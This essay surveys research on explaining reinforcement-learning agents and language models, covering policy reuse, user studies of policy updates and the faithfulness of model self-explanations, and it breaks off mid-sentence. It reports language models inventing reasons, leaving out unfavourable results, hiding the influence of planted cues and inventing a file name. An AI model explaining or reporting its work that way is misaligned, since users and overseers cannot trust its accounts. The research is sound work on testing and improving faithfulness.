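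One option is to remove part of the agent's earlier learning and compare the results. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) studies a robot whose turning suddenly becomes less effective at round 16 of 30, without any announcement. The experiment separately varies whether each revision starts from the previous policy or a default one, and whether the controller's networks and stored experience carry over. A further condition starts from the default policy but makes the old one available as a reference. Comparing these conditions can show how much each kind of earlier learning helps or hurts as a whole, but not which habits are responsible.

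Agents that choose between complete old policies give a finer-grained record. The method in *Context-Aware Policy Reuse* (2018) learns which old policy to follow and when to stop following it. A log of its choices might show that the parcel robot used its warehouse policy as far as the lift and its office policy after that. If the policy is a program, comparing the old and new versions line by line shows which parts were kept. A prompt in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) supplies an existing program, the environment's source code and a description of the new setting, and requests a revised program without allowing any trial runs. Unchanged lines may still have different effects, for instance if the line is "avoid mud when the detour has a lower penalty" and the penalty for mud, which is set elsewhere, has changed.

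Campbell and colleagues developed introspective action advising to show where an old policy remains useful. The old policy acts as a teacher while a new one, the student, learns. In each state $s$, the student follows the teacher's advice only if

$$\left| V_{\text{new}}(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s) \right| \le \epsilon$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is the value of following the old policy in the old task, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is the value of following that same policy in the new task. The software estimates $V_{\text{new}}$ by training a copy of the old estimates on the new rewards. It waits before giving advice so that these estimates can improve, then gives advice less and less often.

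They tried this in a four-room grid where the old task had no doors and the new one had a locked door between the agent and its goal. In one episode, the teacher kept advising the student to head for the door before it had the key. The software blocked this advice, and the student fetched the key. Once the student was past the door, the software allowed advice again, and the advice corrected a wrong turn. The student earned 66% more reward than an agent that learned from scratch. Advice that faded over time but had no filter gave a 48% improvement, and constant advice produced no useful policy.

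Results were more modest when a policy for the Atari game Air Raid was used to help train agents for ten other games. The method improved performance on nine of them, and the changes ranged from a 10% loss to a 99% gain. The median gain was 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.4% from unfiltered fading advice.

Anyone can look through the states where the student followed advice, which makes the transfer easier to inspect than copied weights. But for the parcel robot, the filter would pass on bad advice and block good advice. At the fork, the old policy takes the dry route, which is worth 4 in both tasks because it has no mud. The two values match, so the software passes on the advice to turn towards the dry route, although the muddy one is now better. One step along the muddy route, just before the mud, the old policy would carry on, since turning back takes longer. Carrying on used to be worth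 $10 - 3 - 3 = 4$ and is now worth $10 - 3 - 1 = 6$, so the software blocks this correct advice if the threshold is below 2.

The filter detects where following the old policy still earns as much reward as it used to, which is not always where its actions are still best. Campbell and colleagues recognise this, which is one reason the advice fades. The record also covers only training. By the end, the student may have dropped much of what it copied, so a user would need to compare the two finished policies to find out what remained.

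### Tracing an adaptation to earlier tasks

Another way to explain what an agent kept is to say where it came from. TLXML, by Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025), in *TLXML*, scores each training task by its influence on how a model adapts to a new one. The underlying question is what would happen if task $j$ had counted slightly more in training:

$$I(i,j) = \left.\frac{dL_i}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon = 0}$$

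$L_i$ is the model's error on new task $i$ after adapting to it, and $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on training task $j$. A negative result means that more weight on task $j$ would have reduced the error. Retraining the model once for every task would take far too long, so the method estimates the effect from the slope and curvature of the training error. It first estimates how the model's starting point would shift, then how that shift would change the adapted model.

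In one check, the researchers gave a small network new tasks that were copies of its training tasks. The matching training task should have ranked first, but on average it was 12.6 places from the top. The calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which wasn't true in some directions. When the researchers left those directions out, the matching task ranked first every time. In another test, they mixed meaningless tasks into the training set. For 113 of 128 new tasks, the method scored the normal training tasks higher on average than the meaningless ones.

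All of these experiments used classification, mostly of images. Mitsuka and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to reinforcement learning because its formulas only need gradients, but they have not tried it on sequential policies. The estimates could be much less accurate for reinforcement learning because an agent collects its own data. Putting more weight on one task changes the policy, which then changes the states the agent visits and learns from, whereas a classifier's training images stay the same whatever weight each task gets.

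Even an accurate score doesn't show what an agent learned from its earlier training. If a developer found out that the parcel robot's new route was influenced most by its training in a building with wet floors, she would know which training to examine. But she still wouldn't know whether the robot had learned there that wet floors are harmless or that short routes are good.

*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) shows the changes inside a policy network as an agent learns. The agent learns household jobs, such as heating an apple, by practising subtasks like "open microwave 1". After each subtask, the software draws the network as circles joined by lines, with thicker lines for larger weight changes. A second network picks out the changes that seem to matter most for success, using the parts of the policy that are active when the agent is tested. A predictor estimates how much practising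 each subtask would improve the agent, and the software uses these estimates to choose the next subtask.

The agent completed 80% of the household jobs, compared with 4% for an ordinary PPO agent. With two other methods for picking out important changes, success dropped to 64% and 52%. The benefit was less consistent on six standard control tasks. With PPO as the training method, performance improved on four and got worse on two, after 10% less training. So the software's selection of changes is useful for planning an agent's practice, at least in the household simulator.

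It is much less clear that the diagrams explain anything to a person. Ao and colleagues noticed that "open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1" changed overlapping parts of the network, and suggested that both require knowing where the microwave is. That is plausible, but the subtasks also share an approach path and a view of the same kitchen, and the diagram doesn't show which of these explains the overlap. Saliency maps have the same weakness, since people can explain a bright area with a story that nobody has tested. The paper's charts of which subtasks the agent practised are easier to follow. "Put" was the most common at first, then "look", "pick" and "find" became more frequent, and later other skills replaced these.

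### Undoing the change that caused a surprise

A user may expect the robot to avoid mud and then see it drive through. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain such surprises by searching for the smallest change to the environment that would make the agent do what the user expected.

One example is a taxi that drives away from its passenger at the start of a job, when an observer expects it to go straight to the passenger. The software first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still drives away, so the walls aren't the reason. Next, the software removes the need for fuel. The retrained taxi drives to the passenger, which suggests that the observer didn't know the taxi had to refuel.

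The search starts from the real environment and tries changes, alone and in combination, in order of total size. It stops when the agent's actions match the observer's expectations in every state where she has them. Each attempt may require retraining, so the researchers reuse earlier policies and test groups of changes together. For instance, if removing all the walls makes no difference, the search doesn't test removing them individually. In tests on 12 environments, these shortcuts made the search more than seven times as fast in one case. The fastest version matched 84% of the expected behaviour in the worst single-agent environment.

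The method suits adaptation well, though it wasn't designed for it, because the old task supplies a list of changes to try. In the carpet example, the user expects the dry route. Putting the mud penalty back to 3 sends the robot over the carpet, and closing the door leaves it on the muddy route. Only the two changes together bring back the dry route, so the explanation has to mention both.

Without such a list, the search can find changes that work but explain nothing. Blocking the muddy route would also send the robot along the dry one, although nobody had unblocked it. Finkelstein and colleagues note that the explanations are meaningful only if the available changes mean something to the observer. Their observer was simulated and lacked some information about the environment, and they left it to others to translate the explanations into ordinary language. The experiments therefore show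 that software can find these changes, but they don't test whether people find them helpful.

### Can people tell whether an update helped?

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested explanations of updated policies with human participants. Participants trained an agent on a small grid with coloured balls and lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. All participants knew these values and played three practice games.

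They then went through five rounds. In each one, they watched the agent play and corrected any action they disagreed with. The software responded with an updated agent, and participants decided whether to adopt it or keep the old one. The researchers told them beforehand that updates could make the agent worse. Of 308 people recruited, 280 remained after exclusions, in four groups:

| Group | People | What they saw after an update |
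|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had changed, with no choice about adopting it |
| Same board | 62 | Both agents, side by side, on the board where they had given feedback |
| Random board | 76 | Both agents on one of 18 boards, picked at random |
| Largest difference | 73 | Both agents on a board where their scores differed most |

The main measure was whether people chose the agent with the higher average score over all 18 boards. The group that saw the largest difference did significantly better than each of the others. It differed only slightly from the same-board group on helpful updates, but on harmful updates it chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group, where guessing would give 50%. People in the same-board group therefore accepted most of the updates that made their agent worse.

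The same-board group was the most accurate when the researchers counted only the score on the board where people had given feedback. It recognised 89.8% of helpful updates, compared with 77.7% for the largest-difference group. This makes sense, because participants in the same-board group had just watched both agents play on that board. However, an agent can improve there and get worse on almost every other board.

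People who saw the largest difference also ended up with better agents. Their agents averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. At the end, everyone chose whether to play a final game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score. The largest-difference group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. That group also let the agent play most often, but its lead was clearly significant only over the random-board group.

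Satisfaction ratings barely reflected any of this. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board, with no significant differences. The notice-only group wasn't asked. The same-board group gave significantly higher ratings than the other two on one item, about seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. A company that chose a display by customer satisfaction might well pick the one that led people to accept most of the harmful updates.

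The effect on harmful updates is large enough to be fairly convincing, but three features of the design limit how far it generalizes. The most important is that the agents didn't learn from the feedback. The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different weights for balls and lava, and the software switched to whichever nearby policy best matched a participant's corrections. Every update was therefore a switch between two finished policies with distinct preferences. Real training can produce smaller and stranger changes, such as different play in only one corner of the board, and these could be harder to notice or judge.

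Second, the software needed the true point values to find the board with the largest difference. With those values, it could also have calculated both averages and shown people which agent was better. People are usually asked for feedback because their preferences are unknown, and in that case the software would have to select boards another way. For example, the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm uses the agents' own values.

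The board with the largest difference can also be unrepresentative. For example, an update might gain the parcel robot 1 point on each of nine floor plans and lose it 5 on a tenth. The robot gains 0.4 points on average, but the software would show the tenth floor plan, and a sensible viewer would reject the update. Showing one extreme case and one typical case might avoid this. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the largest difference with the same board, so that people see both what their feedback did and what else changed.

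### What people assume when they watch an agent learn

People bring their own assumptions to an explanation. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what people infer about a learning agent from its behaviour alone. The researchers first interviewed nine people who watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. The participants talked about what the agent wanted, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned, and these became the study's four themes.

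In the second study, 34 people watched two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. After each video, participants rated how relevant each theme was and answered a question about it. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 statements, which the researchers sorted into four groups per theme, or 16 in all. The groups for the learning theme, for example, were exploring, feedback, reasoning and no learning.

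People were good at seeing progress. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned rose over time, and they correctly noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later. By the last video, they had almost stopped saying that a robot lacked knowledge. They were less reliable at identifying goals. One interviewee thought the agent on the lake was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Others described robots as working out plans or deliberately testing the limits of their arms, although the movements came from a training algorithm with no such intentions.

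These assumptions matter most when they are about what the agent took the task to be. Someone who sees the parcel robot cross mud for the first time may think it is in a hurry. She would then expect it to drive faster and take other short cuts, and a replay of the new route wouldn't correct her. Telling her that the penalty for mud has dropped and that the value of time hasn't changed would correct the mistake directly.

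The study has some limits. Hilpert and colleagues asked participants what goals and knowledge the robot had, which may have encouraged them to attribute both to it. One researcher did most of the sorting, though others reviewed the results. The researchers also gave participants no explanations, so the study shows what explanations have to correct but not which ones succeed.

### Which of the four answers have had user tests

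People's understanding of **what the agent now does differently** has been tested most directly, in *Assessing Policy Updates*. But participants judged whether the new agent was better and did not have to predict its actions, so they could correctly reject an update without being able to say what had changed.

Researchers have only indirectly tested explanations of **what is different about the task**. In the coffee-making study by Singh and colleagues, pictures of what an agent expected helped people identify an object that someone had moved, removed or blocked. The agent had failed to adapt, so participants were explaining a failure rather than a new policy. No one has run this kind of test on the exact descriptions from the task algebra or from reward weights.

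In a robot-arm study, Merker and colleagues tested whether telling people what the agent took the task to be helps them teach it. Participants gave better demonstrations after hearing what the robot was unsure about. It is still unknown whether people can predict an adapted agent's behaviour from the task it inferred, even when that task is in a readable form such as a subtask graph.

None of the work on advice, influence scores or policy diagrams has tested explanations of **what the agent kept** with users. Campbell and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with example episodes, and Ao and colleagues support theirs with improved training. What the agent kept may be the most valuable of the four answers for users, since they would then know which of their old predictions they can still rely on.

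## Explanations in ordinary language, including an agent's own

People need some practice to read reward bars, decision trees or temporal logic. A language model can put the same information into a paragraph and answer questions such as "why did it do that?". The model may describe another agent's policy, such as the parcel robot's, or give reasons for its own answers or actions. A description of the parcel robot comes from numbers that a user can look up. When a language model explains itself, there are usually no such numbers, so researchers have to test the explanation's predictions.

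### A language model that describes another agent

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places five language-model assistants between a user and a trained policy. Its test case is a standard control problem with four connected water tanks. Every 20 seconds, the policy sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels that change over time. Correcting the level in one of these tanks can disturb the other.

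The first assistant, the coordinator, reads the question and picks a tool:

| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| Which measurement mattered most? | Scores for how much each input raised or lowered the voltages |
| What is the agent trying to achieve? | Expected rewards, split by source and time |
| Why not set pump 1 to 2.5? | A simulation with that voltage |
| Why not act more cautiously? | A simulation with smoothed voltages |
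| Why not use an on-off controller? | A simulation with a newly written policy |

For a word like "cautiously", the coordinator has to choose a number. The software moves each voltage only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's choice:

$$a^{\text{new}}_t = a^{\text{new}}_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a^{\text{old}}_t - a^{\text{new}}_{t-1})$$

If a pump is at 4 and the policy would set it to 6, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 gives 4.6. An $\alpha$ of 1.5 gives 7, which would suit a question about acting more aggressively.

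A request for a new policy needs new code:

1. The coder writes the policy as a short program, and the software runs it.
2. If the program crashes, the debugger reads the code and the error message and suggests a fix.
3. If it runs, the evaluator checks whether it does what the user asked. In one case, it noticed that a pump did not always go to full power when the water was low, as the user had requested.
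4. The coder tries again after any failure, up to a limit of ten attempts in the experiments.

Kim and colleagues wrote 90 sample questions to test the coordinator. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 picked the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time, and the smallest model they tried did so 88.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 also got the details right every time, such as the voltages and times to simulate. For ten requests for new policies, the debugger reduced the numbers of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often hit the same error repeatedly.

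These results show that the system usually runs the analysis the user wanted, but not that its explanations are true or that people understand them. Kim and colleagues themselves judged the explanations and did not test them on users.

### Reasons that no tool returned

The evaluator checks code, but nothing in the system checks the answers the explainer writes. The explainer also has a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate the results to how the tanks work, so it has plenty of material to come up with its own reasons.

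One sample question was which measurement contributed most to the agent's decision at 4,020 seconds. The tool gave tank 2's distance from its target a score of +5.8 for pump 1, and tank 1's distance a score of −1.35 for pump 2. The answer reported both numbers correctly, but added that they reflected "the agent's focus on minimizing the most significant errors". The scores show which inputs moved the voltages, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. A badly trained policy that pushed tank 2 further from its target could get the same scores.

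Another question was what the agent was trying to achieve at 4,000 seconds. The chart showed a large expected penalty for tank 2 immediately afterwards, so the answer was that the agent was prioritizing tank 2. But the reward gives both lower tanks equal weight, and the targets change every 800 seconds, including at 4,000. If tank 2's new target was far from its current level, any agent would have faced a large penalty at first.

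An answer can also leave out a simulation result. When a target changes, a tank's level sometimes moves the wrong way before it recovers. To see if this was avoidable in tank 1, Kim and colleagues simulated the opposite control behaviour for 200 seconds. They report that it immediately reduced the problem in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. Yet a sample answer to this question is that the change made control worse both immediately and in the long run, with no mention of the improvement in tank 1.

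A user can check an answer by looking for the number that supports each claim. Any claim without one is the language model's interpretation, though an engineer may still be able to test it. If the policy changed pump 1's voltage to correct tank 2, then keeping the old voltage in a simulation should leave tank 2 further from its target. The engineer could also give the language model altered numbers, for example by swapping the two tanks' values. If it still gives the same reasons, they came from the description of the tanks and not from the policy.

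### Testing an explanation by prediction

When a language model is the agent, its state is the text so far and its action is what it writes next, which may be an answer or a command to other software. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such a model can explain itself by introspection, arguing that it produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how that process worked. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers worse.

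Researchers can still test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model, a property called counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a version with two rounds of prediction:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and explanation.
2. Change the question and record the model's new answer.
3. Show a predictor, who may be a person or another model, the original question, the original answer and the changed question. The predictor guesses the new answer.
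4. Add the explanation and have the predictor guess again.
5. Repeat this for many questions and compare the accuracy of the two sets of guesses.

Suppose a model decides that a 45-year-old patient doesn't have heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. Someone then has to predict the model's answer for the same patient at 65. She might expect the same answer if she hadn't seen the explanation, but after reading it she would expect the answer to change. If it does change, the explanation has helped her predict it.

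Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible. They call it Normalized Simulatability Gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations removed 9 of 30 errors, so the gain is 30%. An improvement from 90 to 93 is also a 30% gain. A drop from 70 to 64 is a gain of −20%, which means the explanations misled the predictor.

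A high gain doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The colleague who thought the parcel robot was keeping its wheels clean also predicted correctly until the task changed. The result therefore depends on which changed questions the researchers choose.

### Do self-explanations help?

Two studies from early 2026 reached positive conclusions, but with gains of very different sizes. The second was by Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

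| | Mayne and colleagues | Hong and Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Models explained | 18, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 |
| Questions | Yes-or-no judgements about patients, employees and others, plus moral dilemmas | General-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers |
| Changed questions | 7,000 similar cases, mostly real records that differed in one or two features | Seven kinds, such as swapping a word or adding a fact |
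| Predictors | Five language models | 28 people and two language models |
| Main result | Gains of 11.0% to 36.5% | People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% |

In the study by Mayne and colleagues, predictors predicted GPT-5.2 correctly 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.1% with them. Explanations from each of the 18 models improved predictions on average. Gains varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse overall.

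Hong and Roth's participants saw only GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy improved by just 2 percentage points, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Judging the explanations by how well people felt they understood the model would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

The type of question probably explains part of the difference. A patient's record has a limited number of features, so an explanation can name the ones that decided the answer. A changed question about general knowledge may depend on facts the explanation never mentioned. Hong and Roth's participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. But one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

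How much explanations improve accuracy also depends on the predictor. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points for the two strongest language models used as predictors and by 11 or 12 for the others. The predictors also predicted too many changes. When the answer of the model being explained had stayed the same, they predicted a different one in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. So some of the gain came from correcting this bias, and people without it might gain less.

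Hong and Roth's language-model predictors also improved much more than people did, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker one. But these models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. In one typical comparison, the stronger model's overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, mostly because it guessed on 91.9% of questions instead of 76.8%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

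Using models as substitutes for people in these tests is therefore risky. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does so, citing earlier work that found a correlation with human ratings of how useful explanations were. But Hong and Roth's language-model predictor made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

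Explanations can improve predictions on average even when some of them are very misleading. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

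Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations of itself contain information that another model's explanations lack. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Average gains fell from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop was consistent across model families, which suggests that self-explanations contain some extra information. But explanations from other models, which had no access to the inner workings of the model being explained, still provided most of the benefit.

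### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Nobody has a collection of true explanations to train on, so researchers build training data from what models do when their inputs change. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a text in turn and recorded which word's absence affected the model's confidence most. They then trained the model to name that word, and tested whether hiding the word it named changed its answer.

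On a sentiment task, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger of the two models. Results also improved when the model could name several words, and training in one style of explanation helped with others, such as rewriting a sentence to reverse the answer. Most explanations still failed, but the test is strict, since a word can matter without determining the answer by itself.

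Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to make models' explanations of their own answers more faithful. They inserted a random word or a hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into a question. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't. They measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. In two small models, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 and 0.40 with random words and to 0.66 and 0.61 with hints.

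The skill carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of insertion. One model trained on random words reached 0.18 on hints, but the other showed no such effect. Training on hints didn't help with random words. Cheah and colleagues also warn that before training they recorded which insertions mattered and did not update these records afterwards, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' answers shifting to match the old records.

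They also used ordinary supervised training to teach models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got much better at detecting this influence, but still didn't mention the insertions when they explained their answers.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning that models write before they answer. They planted cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to describe the cue's influence more openly, and was then trained on the new version.

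After this training, the second model caught 87% of influenced answers on a test of logical entailment, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. The trained model could still defer to the professor, but its output now acknowledged the influence. The improvement extended to cues that were not in the training data, but barely to cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect.

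When Hase and Potts trained models on more general changes to questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on planted cues didn't help with the general changes, or vice versa.

Real behaviour has more varied causes than a planted cue. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that looks for odd responses in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find out what caused those responses. In one case, a model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the software renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

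Two models were trained to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases, on conversations from a different source and on planted cues, although their training had not targeted any cues. The training transferred much more broadly than in the other studies. Even so, the models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that simply read the conversation.

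Training the models to explain the causes in their own words worked less well. The larger model got better at identifying planted cues, from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one did not. For other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong. It may therefore be safer to ask a trained model "would you have answered differently without this line?" than "why did you answer that?" Removing the line and running the model again is better still, where possible.

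Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about one of them, and both predicted that model's behaviour equally well, so they found no sign that it had special knowledge of itself. This makes the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found a weak reason to trust what a model writes about itself. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Karvonen and colleagues tested trained predictions and Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from ordinary models.

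### Agents that act over many steps

Almost all of this evidence is about single answers. Even the agent cases in Karvonen and colleagues' data mostly show why a model gave a particular response. For example, one model invented a file name for a command because its instructions told it to reply with no other text. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

*TriEx* (2026) studies a longer task, in which language models play a poker-like game and give reasons for each decision. The researchers compared the reasons with the action taken and with quantities that can be calculated, such as the odds. Most reasons passed this check in the first stage, when players have little information. As the game grew more complex, the share that looked like after-the-fact justification rose sharply. The check can reject real reasons when a player miscalculates the odds and acts on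 its mistake, and it can accept reasons that match the odds but played no part in the decision.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) likewise points to evidence that agents' plans and their reasons for using tools may not determine what the agents do. For example, an agent could write a five-step plan but then choose each action from the latest message on the screen, so deleting the plan would not change its actions.

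A person can predict single actions accurately and still rarely predict a whole task correctly. If she is right about each action 90% of the time and her errors are independent, she will get every action in a 20-action task right only about 12% of the time. One early change can also alter everything the agent sees afterwards. Suppose a language model steers the parcel robot and writes that it is taking the dry corridor because the other one is muddy. If we remove the mud and the robot takes the other corridor, it may meet a locked door and need a new plan that the explanation didn't cover.

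Reading the agent's reasoning at each step would help, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Researchers can still save the agent's situation just before an action, change what it gave as its reason, and run it several times from that point. They could then ask people to predict both the next action and the final result, with and without the explanation, because an explanation might help people predict only the next action.

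## Testing what people understand

Researchers rarely test whether explanations work on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 (0.7%) with any human study. Researchers who do run such studies often only ask participants whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these ratings measure what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. They want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people do, using tasks whose results they can observe and score.

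### Six kinds of test

| Test | Question about the parcel robot | How to score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it move now? | Answer "straight on" in every corridor |
| New situation | What route will it take on this floor plan? | Pick the shortest route, if that is usually right |
| Goal | Is it trying to deliver quickly, stay clean or save power? | Rule out the goals that sound silly |
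| Fault | Is something wrong with this robot, and if so, what? | Report a fault every time |
| Reliance | Should it deliver this parcel, or should you? | Always choose the robot, if it rarely fails |
| Teamwork | How many parcels can you deliver together in an hour? | Be quick at delivering parcels |

**Predicting the next action** is the easiest test to set up and mark. On the dry route, the robot makes six moves, and only the turn at the fork depends on mud. Someone who knows nothing about mud and tosses a coin at the fork will predict 92% of the moves correctly on average. Gyevnar and Towers add that an agent may take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them may show little about its wider plan. The test also can't be used with any explanation that mentions the next action.

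Some researchers ask people for a prediction, show them an explanation and then ask again. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action significantly better after reading the new method's explanations, and about as well as with explanations written by experts. A second attempt also gives people more time to think, so it was useful that the study tested weaker explanations in the same way.

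**Predicting a route in a new situation** requires people to apply what they learned about mud and steps to a floor plan they haven't seen. This tests a mental model better, but people can still pass with a wrong one. The colleague who thinks the robot is keeping its wheels clean will predict correctly on any floor plan where that belief and the true penalties lead to the same route.

**Naming the goal** tests whether people understand the agent's long-term purpose, which a single action may not reveal. The difficulty depends heavily on which goals people choose between. Telling "deliver parcels" from "clean the floors" is much easier than telling "deliver parcels quickly" from "deliver parcels cheaply".

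Developers need explanations to **find faults**, so a test of whether explanations help has to include robots that work properly as well as broken ones. Someone who reports a fault in nine out of ten broken robots, but also in eight out of ten working ones, can barely tell them apart.

A test of **deciding when to rely on the agent** needs enough cases in which the agent would fail. If the parcel robot completes 90% of its deliveries, someone who always relies on it scores 90%. Researchers should therefore count two errors separately: relying on the robot when it would fail, and refusing when it would succeed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, for example, people who compared two agents on only one familiar board accepted most of the harmful updates. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human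 mental models of self-driving cars*, put explanations into a real self-driving car and found that they helped the driver predict the car's behaviour and adjust to it.

**Working with the agent** is the test closest to real use, but the score depends on much more than understanding, including how good the person and the agent are at the job. Gyevnar and Towers suggest also counting conflicts, such as the two blocking each other or starting on the same subtask.

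### Can people name an agent's goal?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. Each agent had its own reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while a pill has turned it blue.
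- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so the best policy is to die quickly.

The 100 participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose that agent's goal from the four. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and said how confident they were each time. One kind was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another used a chart and a sentence written by a language model to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two were a saliency map and a sentence naming the agent's next action.

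The researchers paired each of 20 screens with all four agents, so people could not tell the goal from the screen alone. People who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Right answers out of 400 | Reported accuracy | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 213 | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 140 | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 115 | 28.7% | 3.50 |
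| Saliency map | 91 | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The counts come from Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), which covers the same study. Percentages calculated from these counts differ from the reported ones by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

The two explanations that looked further ahead did best. But even with the video, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one (46 answers) slightly more often than they identified it correctly (41). With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

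Unlike the other explanations, the video shows the agent playing. This gives it an advantage, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the method that finds similar situations. A comparison group that watched ordinary clips of the same agent would have shown this. Towers and colleagues also note that they asked only four questions per explanation, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after the introductory questions.

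### How far guessing can get

If everyone guesses, the number of right answers out of 400 follows a binomial distribution, with

$$\text{mean} = 400 \times 0.25 = 100 \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{400 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 8.7$$

If people are only guessing, the total will be within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time, or between 83 and 117 right answers (21% to 29%). The totals for the next-action sentences (115) and the saliency maps (91) are both inside this range. The total for the reward summaries (140) is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and guessing would produce a total that high in far fewer than one in 100,000 studies. The total for the videos (213) is 13 standard deviations above the mean.

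So people with reward summaries did better than chance. But the results for each goal show that they had learned very little:

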